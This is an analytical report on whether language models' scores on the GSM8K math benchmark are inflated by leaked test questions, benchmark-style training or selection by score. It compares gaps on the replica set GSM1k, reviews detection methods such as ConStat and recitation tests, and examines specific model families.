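
Log-odds become unreliable near 100%. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), one model scores 99.0% on the English source questions and 97.4% on the synthetic variants, a loss of only 1.6 points but almost 1.0 in log-odds. That is four times Phi-2's log-odds loss on GSM1k. The source score corresponds to one wrong answer in 100 and has a 95% interval of 94.6% to 99.8%. A second wrong answer would have removed most of the apparent loss.

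### How do models with similar scores compare?

Ten models score between 75% and 80% on GSM8K in the final results of Zhang and colleagues:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| mistral-medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| mistral-small | 79.0 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 76.7 | 74.8 | 2.0 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 |
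| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 79.2 | 79.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

The six models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families lose 3.2 points on average, while the four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gain 0.5. But models with equal scores may differ in ability, because the marking program misread many correct answers from some closed models. When people extracted the answers by hand, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 89.6% of GSM8K, so it should be compared with much stronger models. Gemini 1.0 Pro is a better comparison, because human marking raised its GSM8K score only to 80.5%. Its gap was then 0.7 points, still far smaller than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's.

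Two comparisons involve only open-weight models. The base version of Databricks's DBRX scored 73.1% on the older GSM8K problems and 71.9% on the new GSM1k ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored higher than DBRX on GSM8K but lower on GSM1k. Llama-2-70b and Xwin-Math-7B both solved 55.2% of GSM8K, so overall accuracy can't explain why Xwin-Math-7B lost 6.0 points on GSM1k and Llama-2-70b lost 0.8.

Extending this comparison to all the models gives a rough estimate of how much of each family's gap remains. The calculation here leaves out DeepSeek's mathematics model, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash because of their misread answers. It sorts the other 59 models into four groups by GSM8K accuracy:

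| GSM8K accuracy | Models | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 18 | 1.5 |
| 40% to 70% | 16 | 4.3 |
| 70% to 85% | 14 | 2.4 |
| 85% or more | 11 | 0.9 |

Gaps are largest for models with mid-range accuracy. A constant loss in log-odds would produce this pattern. A loss of 0.15 lowers accuracy by about 2.3 points at 20% accuracy, 3.7 at 50% and 1.4 at 90%. Both Yi models are in the group with the largest gaps, and most of the GPT models are in the group with the smallest.

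The next table shows how much larger each model's gap is than the mean gap of other families' models in its group, averaged by family. Familiarity raises GSM8K scores and could put a model in the wrong group, so the last column groups models by GSM1k accuracy instead.

| Family | Mean gap | Left after grouping by GSM8K | Left after grouping by GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 5.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Xwin-Math | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
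| Phi | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral (own models) | 2.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Gemini (three models) | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Claude (two models) | 0.3 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT | 0.1 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2 | 0.7 | −1.9 | −2.3 |

About half of Phi's gap remains, along with a third to a half of Yi's and Xwin-Math's and a third of Llama 3's. These estimates are imprecise enough that the order of the top four families is uncertain. Even if the models' chance errors were independent, they could move the mean of the two Yi models by about 2.6 points either way and that of the six Phi models by about 1.3.

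The remainders are also relative to the comparison groups. Many models in those groups may be familiar with GSM8K too, and subtracting their mean gap removes the effect of any familiarity they share with the family. Mistral's remainder of about zero means that its models lose about as much accuracy as others of similar capability, many of which also lose points on fresh problems.

### Do larger models in a family lose less?

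Comparing sizes within a family holds the developer constant, and often some of the data and training methods too. The results differ between families:

| Model | GSM8K | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds | Gap with the alternative prompt, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2 | 5.4 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 6.2 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7 | 1.1 | 0.07 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
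| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2 | 6.0 | 0.24 | 3.3 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 6.4 | 0.27 | 4.2 |
| Xwin-Math-70B | 80.6 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 4.0 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 75.7 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium-4k | 87.4 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 4.4 | 0.34 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-7b | 14.1 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-13b | 23.6 | −1.1 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
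| Llama-2-70b | 55.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 | −1.3 |

Llama 3 is the clearest case of a larger model losing less. The gaps of its two instruction-tuned versions differ by 4.8 points, more than two standard errors if their chance errors are independent, but by only 0.14 in log-odds, less than one standard error. It is therefore hard to tell whether the larger model holds up better or loses fewer points because it starts from a higher accuracy, where the same change in log-odds is fewer points. The same is true of Xwin-Math, whose largest model has a much smaller gap than the others in points but nearly the same gap in log-odds.

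Phi-3's gap shows no clear trend with model size. The "4k" and "128k" in the names refer to how many thousand tokens of text the model can handle at once. Under the standard prompt, the 128k version has the smaller gap at the mini size and the larger gap at the medium size. Both results reverse under the alternative prompt, so most of these differences are probably due to chance or the prompt.

None of Llama 2's three gaps is significant in a two-tailed test, although even the largest model solves only 55% of the problems. Limited ability alone does not produce a large gap. A model also needs some advantage on the old problems, and Llama 2's base models seem to have had little of one.

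### Is Mistral Large evidence that capability protects a model?

Zhang and colleagues propose two explanations for the small gaps of frontier models. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they were trained on GSM8K, or their developers may keep benchmark questions out of the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and they thought it unlikely that Mistral AI had cleaned the data only for its largest model.

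The reasoning is plausible, but the final results give it little support. Mistral Large has a gap of −0.1 points, while the other nine models average 2.5. The standard error of Mistral Large's gap is about 1.4 points, so the difference is not quite statistically significant, even if the average of the other nine is treated as exact. The evidence looked much stronger in May 2024, when the two Mixtral-8x22B models had gaps above 9 points. Those gaps later shrank to 2.0 and 2.6.

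Like Mistral Large, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 has a small gap. It solves only 42.8% of GSM8K and loses 0.9 points, so a small gap does not require exceptional ability. Mistral Large loses 1.7 points under human marking, or about 0.17 in log-odds, which is slightly more than the Mistral family's average of 0.12 under machine marking.

Even a gap of zero could have other explanations. Mistral AI may have used newer or broader data for the large model without making a special effort to clean it. Llama 3 is stronger evidence for the capability explanation because two larger models do better than two smaller ones, but outsiders would still need to know that Meta gave both sizes similar exposure to GSM8K.

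### What does ConStat find after adjusting for ability?

Dekoninck and colleagues designed ConStat to estimate how far a model's benchmark score exceeds what its ability elsewhere would predict. They call any such excess contamination, whatever its cause. ConStat works as follows:

1. A set of reference models takes both the original benchmark and a reference test of the same skill.
2. The method ranks the models' scores separately on each test and pairs the scores at each rank. The third-best score on one test, for example, goes with the third-best on the other.
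3. It fits a smooth curve, H, through the pairs. H converts a score on the reference test into the expected score on the original.
4. For the model under examination, the estimated excess is

δ = score on the original − H(score on the reference test)

5. It repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of both the questions and the reference models, to measure the uncertainty.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on a reference test. The curve predicts that it will score 37% on the original test, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting the two scores directly would give 12 points and would not account for the original being harder.

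How to interpret the excess depends on the reference test. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds: rewordings of the original questions, about 1,000 new questions per benchmark written by GPT-4 Turbo, and existing benchmarks of the same skill. The GPT-4 Turbo questions are the closest to a fresh replica set.

The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. Using the new questions, ConStat detected 60 of the 61, and its estimates closely followed the true excess (r² = 0.94). It missed a version of Phi-2 with a true excess of 6.5 points on GSM8K, which it estimated at 2.3. An excess that large would be among the largest gaps on GSM1k, so ConStat can miss effects of the size that matters here.

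Among the 20 models they had chosen as references, the new questions revealed a significant excess on GSM8K only for Mistral-7B-v0.1. They tested each one against the others and estimated Mistral's excess at 8.3 points, with a 95% lower bound of 4.5. For other models, the estimates on GSM8K were:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Estimated excess | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 39.0 | 8.3 | 0.15% |
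| Qwen-1.5-4B chat | 6.5 | 5.4 | below 0.01% |
| Yi-34B | not given | about 4 | 6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.6 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 55.8 | −0.4 | 59% |

ConStat and GSM1k agree that Llama 2 has little or no excess, but they disagree about Mistral and Phi. Mistral-7B-v0.1 lost only 2.7 points on GSM1k. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points there, yet ConStat found no significant excess for it on the new questions. The source of the questions may matter. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that questions written by a language model are probably easier for that model. Such questions may also suit other models trained on similar machine-written text. GSM1k avoids this problem because people wrote its questions.

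ConStat did flag Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini when the reference test was MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with estimated excesses of 36 and 16 points. These excesses are weak evidence of familiarity with GSM8K. MathQA required an immediate answer, while GSM8K let the models write out their working, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference is why small models trained to reason step by step did badly on MathQA. Several StableLM and InternLM models, from other developers, had similarly large excesses against MathQA.

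Like the grouped comparison above, this method understates the tested model's excess if most of the reference models are familiar with GSM8K, because the curve is then based on inflated scores.

### Does ability explain the losses on GSM-Symbolic?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, looked for explanations of the GSM-Symbolic results other than familiarity. They begin with the variation in scores between the 50 sets of variants. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74% on the original questions. At that accuracy, if the 100 answers in a set are independent draws, chance alone gives the set's score a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.9 points, so chance is enough to produce the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues had presented as a sign of fragile reasoning.

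Ivanova and colleagues then tested each model's loss with Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, and found a significant difference for only 4 of the 25 models. Phi-2, Gemma-7b and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama-3-8B did better. But the published scores for Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B are probably copying errors. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, Gemma-7b lost only 0.3 points and Llama-3-8B lost 7.6. Excluding those two models' published results leaves significant losses only for Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

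Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a general decline using small sets of models chosen to be roughly independent. They took the newest and largest instruction-tuned model from each family, seven in all, and then repeated the test with the smallest. The two-tailed p-values were 0.047 and 0.078, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

Differences in arithmetic skill may also explain why some models lose more accuracy than others. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the GSM-Symbolic template draws the total from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably two models add numbers of different sizes, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three sums in the problem right. With ranges closer to the original, the estimate rose from 82.1% to 86.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 98.2% to 99.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9 points in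 total on GSM-Symbolic, so weaker arithmetic could account for much of its loss if other templates are similar. Mirzadeh and colleagues maintain that their ranges stay close to the originals and within what the models can calculate accurately, but Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers, which contradicts this.

The 2026 reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues goes further by fitting this equation to each model's individual answers:

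log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁ × variant + b₂ × number size + question effect

"Variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. "Number size" is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so it grows with the number of digits. The question effect is each source question's difficulty. They fitted the equation both with and without the number-size term.

Without that term, the odds ratio e^b₁ gives the odds of solving a variant relative to the odds of solving its original. A value below 1 means a loss. The table averages their results by family:

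| Family | Mean loss in the original study, points | Mean loss in the rerun, points | Average odds ratio in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 | −0.6 | 7.3 | 0.48 |
| Gemma | 5.5 | 3.9 | 0.62 |
| Mistral | 6.9 | 4.9 | 0.65 |

Llama 3, which had seemed to lose nothing, reverses position in the rerun, and Mistral falls from first to last on the odds-ratio scale. Slightly different sets of models account for some of the change. Model updates and small prompt differences may account for more, since the differences in individual models' losses between the two studies had a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

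Phi-2 is the only one of the 20 models whose loss remains significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% on the original GSM8K problems to 39.7% on the GSM-Symbolic variants, an odds ratio of 0.23. But when Długosz and colleagues had it write short Python programs to do the arithmetic, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. They conclude that Phi-2's main difficulty was calculating with larger numbers. Its loss on GSM-Symbolic is therefore poor evidence of familiarity with GSM8K. Its loss on GSM1k needs a different explanation, because Scale AI matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

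### What would separate family from capability?

A single regression could estimate both effects. For model m from family f answering question i, it might take this form:

log-odds(correct) = θₘ − dᵢ + Nᵢ × (β + κθₘ + γ_f + uₘ)

Here θₘ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. Nᵢ is 1 for a GSM1k question and 0 for a GSM8K question, so the terms in brackets apply only to GSM1k. β is a change shared by every model, κ measures how the change depends on ability, and uₘ is specific to one model. The family term γ_f is the quantity of interest, and a negative value means that the family does worse on GSM1k than its ability predicts. Only differences in γ_f between families are meaningful, because a harder set of questions would look the same as a change in β.

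Fitting this equation requires each model's result on each of the 2,524 questions, which the published totals don't provide. The runs must use the same prompt and answer limit, and the marking must be reliable. The equation also requires an estimate of ability from other mathematics tests that the models' developers could not have trained on, because familiarity with GSM8K would inflate an estimate based on it.

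Above all, the families must overlap in ability. In the GSM1k results, most closed models are strong and most models with large gaps are weaker, so a regression would have to extrapolate to a weak Claude or a much stronger Yi. Two Yi models are also too few to separate a family effect from the quirks of the individual models. The GSM1k questions now appear to be public, so researchers could test more sizes and versions of the open-weight families, provided those models finished training before the questions were released.

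Adjusting for ability could also remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate. If a developer trains on many problems in GSM8K's style, the model may get better at grade-school math in general. The regression would count that improvement as ability, although it came from the same training that made the benchmark familiar.

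## Were the test questions in the training data?

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open-weight model from 2026, was almost certainly trained on GSM8K's test questions, because it can write out four-fifths of them word for word with their answers. The evidence is much weaker for Mistral and the other families with gaps on GSM1k. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most of these models, so they look for traces of the questions in the text a model writes and in the probabilities it gives to text.

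### How can a model reveal a leak?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with its parameters can calculate the probability it gives a whole test question. Training on a text raises that text's probability. Suppose a question has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%. The natural logarithm of the question's probability is then −34.7. If repeated training on the question raises each token's probability to 90%, the logarithm rises to −5.3.

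A strong model can assign a high probability to simple, conventional text that was not in its training data, so a high probability alone does not show a leak. The test needs a comparison, such as the newly generated look-alike problems that Wei and colleagues used for the Skywork report. Braun describes another method, in which Oren and colleagues compare the probability of a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the file should not, on average, assign a higher probability to the published order. This method misses questions that entered the training data one at a time.

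The probabilities a model assigns are very weak evidence of whether any single question was in its training data. Braun reproduces published results for models that researchers had deliberately trained once on questions from one benchmark and twice on questions from another. Seven detection methods, most based on probabilities, ranked a question from the training data above one that was not in it between 46% and 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Averaging over a whole test set makes a weak signal easier to detect.

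A completion test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. In GSM8K's first test question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model that is given the text up to the eggs she eats, and then adds exactly four eggs for muffins and a price of $2 per egg, has probably seen the question. However, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a match can be partly guesswork, because the first half of a question narrows down the second.

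The researchers prefer a recitation test. They give a base model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models often continue with more questions in the same format. If these exactly match other test questions, the model can't have copied them from the prompt, because the prompt contained no part of them.

### Is GSM8K more probable under models with larger gaps?

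Zhang and colleagues used the probability test to look for a cause of the GSM1k gaps. For each open model and each GSM8K test question, they calculated

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token, p is the probability the model gives it after the preceding tokens, and c is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. In the example above, the result is −0.17 per character at 50% and −0.03 at 90%.

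Models with larger gaps tended to give GSM8K a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03), which compares only the order of the models on the two quantities. In the abstract, however, they call 0.36 "r²", which would make the correlation 0.6.

The p-value of 0.03 suggests that 0.36 is the correlation, not its square. A correlation of 0.36 has that p-value with about 36 models. If 0.36 were the square, the correlation would be 0.6, which would need only about 13 models to reach that p-value and would have a far lower one with the more than 40 open-weight models in the final results. The square of 0.36 is 0.13, so the models' ranking by probability accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in their ranking by gap.

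An earlier version of the analysis has a similar correlation of 0.32. In that version, each extra point of gap went with an increase of 0.0079 in log-probability per character, which makes the text of a 200-character question about five times as probable.

This is some evidence that familiarity with GSM8K's text contributes to the gaps, but it does not show that the models were trained on the test questions. Training on GSM8K's training problems, which developers may legitimately use, would also make the test questions more predictable, because the same writers produced both. The formula also has no comparison text, so general skill at predicting word problems affects the result. Subtracting each model's result on GSM1k would remove much of that effect.

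Several models also break the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigns GSM8K the lowest probability per character of all the models, and Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, a further-trained version of it, assigns the highest. Yet their accuracy gaps are nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points in the final results. The instruct model was also trained on any test questions in the base model's data, so the further training greatly changed the probability but barely changed the gap. The base model's low probability is strange because stronger models usually predict text better, and it may be a calculation error.

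The Llemma models, a family of open models for mathematics, give GSM8K a high probability but show little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues list no scores for Llemma in their full results, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. Llemma's developers found several GSM8K problems in its public training data but concluded that these did not inflate the results much, and Zhang and colleagues agree. Math-Shepherd, by contrast, has a very large gap but gives GSM8K a fairly low probability.

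Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked test questions probably explain some but not all of the accuracy loss. Developers may also have trained on problems that resemble GSM8K or chosen between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

### Did Mistral train on GSM8K's test questions?

Mistral AI has published the parameters of seven of its ten models in the GSM1k results, but not the data it trained them on. Nobody outside the company can therefore search that data for GSM8K questions, as Llemma's developers did with their own models' training data. Even a search for exact wording would miss semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words.

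The indirect evidence that Mistral's models trained on the test questions is mixed. They lose about as much accuracy on GSM1k as other models of similar ability, although ConStat found an unexplained excess loss for Mistral-7B-v0.1. The probability test puts two versions of one Mistral model at opposite extremes. If leaked questions had caused the family's gaps, the two versions would probably have had more similar results.

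A leak at Mistral is therefore possible but unproven. Zhang and colleagues say it is impossible to be certain without seeing a model's training set. A recitation test on the downloadable base models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and the two Mixtral models, could provide much more direct evidence. Many exact matches would establish a leak, but finding none would not rule one out.

### Which recent models can write out GSM8K?

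Qin and colleagues ran the recitation test in 2026 on four open-weight base models from Chinese companies. For GSM8K, they gave each model a prompt with eight solved examples and one test question. They switched off the signals that normally end an answer, so each model kept writing until it reached 2,048 tokens.

The researchers counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and final answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not count paraphrases. They excluded the question in the prompt and the solved examples, and counted each remaining question once, however often it appeared.

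ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, compared with 5.1% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, 4.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. In one run, ERNIE answered the question about Janet's ducks, then wrote out the second and third questions in the test set, about the fabric in a robe and the profit on a house, along with their worked solutions. Because it followed the order of the test set, it probably trained on a copy of the file, not just on scattered questions from websites.

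An exact match can occasionally occur without a leak. WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, contains pairs that differ in a single word, so a model that sees one sentence can write its partner without having seen it. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, which Qin and colleagues do not count as evidence of a leak. GSM8K has no such pairs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE and MiMo even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a problem that was not in the prompt.

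The test is much better at finding leaks than at ruling them out. It depends on the model continuing from one test question to another, which is less likely if the questions were scattered through the training data. Qin and colleagues say that finding no matches does not show that the training data is clean.

Their result for MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, shows how a leak could go undetected. None of the four models reproduced any of these problems with the exact reference answer, although ERNIE reproduced the question text of 2%. But MATH has 5,000 test problems, so a model that had memorised the full file and recited it in order would usually continue with a problem outside the 500. The researchers compared the output only with those 500, so they would miss most of what such a model had memorised.

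Leaks can also occur after pretraining. Qin and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying the vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges from the hidden tests. An automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These were not mathematics problems, and the judge could make mistakes, but the comparison suggests that exposure to test material can differ between releases in the same family.

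### What would these models score without the leak?

Qin and colleagues also rescored each model, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. They call the new score a conservative measure, and it is not the model's true accuracy.

Marking a question wrong because the model can recite it assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak. A model that could solve every GSM8K question unaided would get an adjusted score of only 20% if it could also recite 80% of them. The adjusted score therefore depends mainly on how much the model can recite.

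Comparing a model's accuracy on the questions it recited with its accuracy on the rest is more useful, and the published scores make this possible. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Recited | Original score | Recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 92 | about 86 |
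| Hy3-preview-Base | 5.1 | 85.3 | 81.0 | about 85 | about 85 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 4.4 | 71.7 | 68.8 | about 66 | about 72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 0.8 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 7 of 10 or 11 questions | about 84 |

ERNIE solved about 86% of the questions it did not recite, so an accuracy of 17% greatly understates its ability. It scored about 6 points higher on the questions it recited, plus or minus about 4 points. If the questions it did not recite were unseen and equally hard, the leak would have added only about 5 points to its GSM8K score.

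Neither condition is certain. ERNIE may have trained on the whole test set and failed to reproduce some questions exactly, which would inflate its accuracy on those questions too. The questions it failed to reproduce may also be longer and harder, which would exaggerate the benefit of the leak. A fresh replica would avoid both problems, but Qin and colleagues did not test the models on GSM1k.

Hy3 and MiMo did no better on the questions they could recite than on the others. ERNIE got about 80 of its recited questions wrong in the ordinary test, although it had written out their correct answers in the recitation test. These results fit Magar and Schwartz's distinction, which Braun cites, between memorising a test item and exploiting it. A model may have memorised an item without the memory changing its answer.

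### How familiar are small models with GSM8K and MATH?

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026) checked four small models for contamination before using the two benchmarks in its experiments. The test, CoDeC, calculates the probability a model assigns to a problem, first alone and then after other problems from the same dataset. The extra problems normally make the text easier to predict, because they show its style and format. If the model has already learned the dataset well, they add little and may interfere with what it has memorised. The contamination score is the percentage of problems whose probability falls.

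| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 78.1 | 70.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.9 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 45.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 1.3 | 14.9 | 0.0 |

Pythia is the baseline because its training data are older than both benchmarks. All four newer models score far above it on GSM8K, and Falcon3 stands out on both benchmarks. But the scores are not the percentages of test questions that leaked, since Pythia scores 14.9% on MATH without having seen the dataset. Perhaps MATH's competition problems were already online, or the contamination test gives false positives.

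The scores may also mix training and test problems. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so more than four-fifths of the 7,043 that Senatorov and colleagues used in their experiments must come from its training set. If they checked the same problems for contamination, a high score could come entirely from legitimate training data. The same applies to MATH, where at least 4,951 of their 9,951 problems must come from the training set.

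Results on GSM8K+ suggest that a score of zero is not reliable either. Senatorov and colleagues made this set by keeping GSM8K's word problems but changing the meaning of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that memorised answers are wrong. Every model scores zero even though the problem text is still familiar, probably because examples of the altered arithmetic make the solutions much easier to predict. This improvement could hide any effect of familiarity with the wording.

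### Had Qwen2.5 seen MATH-500?

Qwen2.5 is the main model family suspected of having seen MATH questions in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) applied the completion test to these models and concluded that their pretraining on web text had exposed them to widely used benchmarks, including MATH-500.

The suspicion that Qwen2.5 had trained on test questions arose from experiments in reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for correct answers. Some researchers found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500, AMC and AIME even when the rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. The training may have made ordinary skills easier to use, or the model may have been recalling the benchmark. The same methods seldom helped Llama models, which is a reason to suspect that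 the cause is particular to Qwen2.5.

For a comparison with problems that cannot have been in the training data, the researchers wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. These problems are very different from competition problems, so the difference between a model's scores on RandomCalculation and MATH-500 is not a replica gap.

Qwen2.5-Math also loses an unusually large amount of accuracy on altered MATH problems. Together with the completion test, these losses make it likely that exposure to MATH's test problems explains part of Qwen2.5's score. Neither result is direct evidence about GSM8K or the later Qwen3 models.

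### Can the gap settle the question?

A positive gap on GSM1k can have causes other than a leak. Braun proposes to separate the causes by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. He would train a simple classifier to tell GSM8K questions from GSM1k questions using activations recorded before the model sees any answer. He would then check whether the activations reveal more about which set a question comes from than its text does.

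If a model had a large gap but its activations revealed nothing extra, that would be evidence that the gap came from adaptation to GSM8K's style rather than from memorised questions. Braun plans to run this experiment on three open models but has not yet done so. One is from the OLMo family, whose training data is public and could be searched directly for the questions.

The method has not yet passed a simpler test, which is detecting a known leak. Braun applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained 7 or 50 times on questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. One of his four comparisons looked significant, with p = 0.0075, but it was for the models trained on the questions 7 times, not 50. After he allowed for uncertainty in his correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745. Until the method passes this test, finding nothing in GSM8K would be weak evidence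 that its questions had not leaked.

Even a model with a gap near zero may have seen test questions, because a leaked question adds to the gap only if the model would otherwise have failed it. If a model solves 75% of the questions unaided, a leak must cover at least 16% of the test set, or about 211 questions, to produce a gap of 4 points, assuming the leaked questions are of average difficulty. Hy3-preview-Base recited about 67 GSM8K questions. At its accuracy of 85%, it would have failed about 10 of them without help, so this leak could add at most 0.8 points to its score. Chance alone can move a gap at that accuracy by almost 3 points.

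Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied methods meant to suppress a model's memory of leaked questions while it answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mixture that included GSM8K training problems, then trained a copy further on 660 of the test questions to contaminate it. For each test question, they sampled 50 answers from both models to estimate the chance of a correct one.

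With one suppression method, LNE-blocking, the contaminated model's average accuracy came within about 2 points of the clean model's. But on individual questions, the chance of a correct answer still differed by 19 points on average. The method left some questions too easy for the contaminated model and made others too hard, and these errors almost cancelled in the average accuracy.

Hou and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, while a replica gap compares one model on two sets of questions, so their result applies only by analogy. But a replica gap is also a difference between averages. If a leak raises a model's GSM8K score by 3 points, and GSM1k is 3 points easier for that model, its gap will be zero.

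## Can look-alike training problems or selection by score create the gap without a leak?

A model can do better on GSM8K than on GSM1k without having trained on any test questions. Its developer may have trained it on benchmark-style data, or used GSM8K scores to choose between data mixtures, training recipes or checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Choosing by score probably adds no more than a few points to a gap. Benchmark-style data can raise a GSM8K score by much more, but most of that gain may carry over to GSM1k because the two sets are closely matched, so the gap can greatly understate the gain.

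### How does choosing the best checkpoint create a gap?

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints that are equally good, each able to solve 75% of GSM8K-style problems in the long run. On the 1,319 test questions, chance spreads their scores around 75% with a standard error of

√( 0.75 × 0.25 / 1,319 ) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best checkpoint scores about 76.8%. The developer releases that one. On fresh problems its luck is gone and it solves 75%, which gives a replica gap of 1.8 points.

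Picking the best of 100 checkpoints instead of ten raises the expected gap only to 3.0 points. Checkpoints from one training run also tend to solve the same questions, which reduces the gain from picking the best. If their chance errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten gains only 0.8 points. Selection could therefore explain much of Mistral's mean gap of 2.3 points on GSM1k, but not Yi's 5.8. The effect is much larger on small tests. On one year's AIME, which has 30 problems, the best of ten independent checkpoints at 75% accuracy would gain about 12 points by luck.

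Developers do choose by benchmark score. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3.1 by training several small models on each candidate mixture and using them to predict how a large model would perform. It then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture and tested it on several key benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) says Google chose Gemma's mixture through similar experiments. Choosing by several benchmarks at once reduces the role of luck on any one of them.

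Selection by score also favors real differences in ability. A training mixture with more word problems may make a model better at all problems in GSM8K's style, and this advantage would carry over to GSM1k. The model would lose only the part of its score that came from luck on the particular GSM8K test questions.

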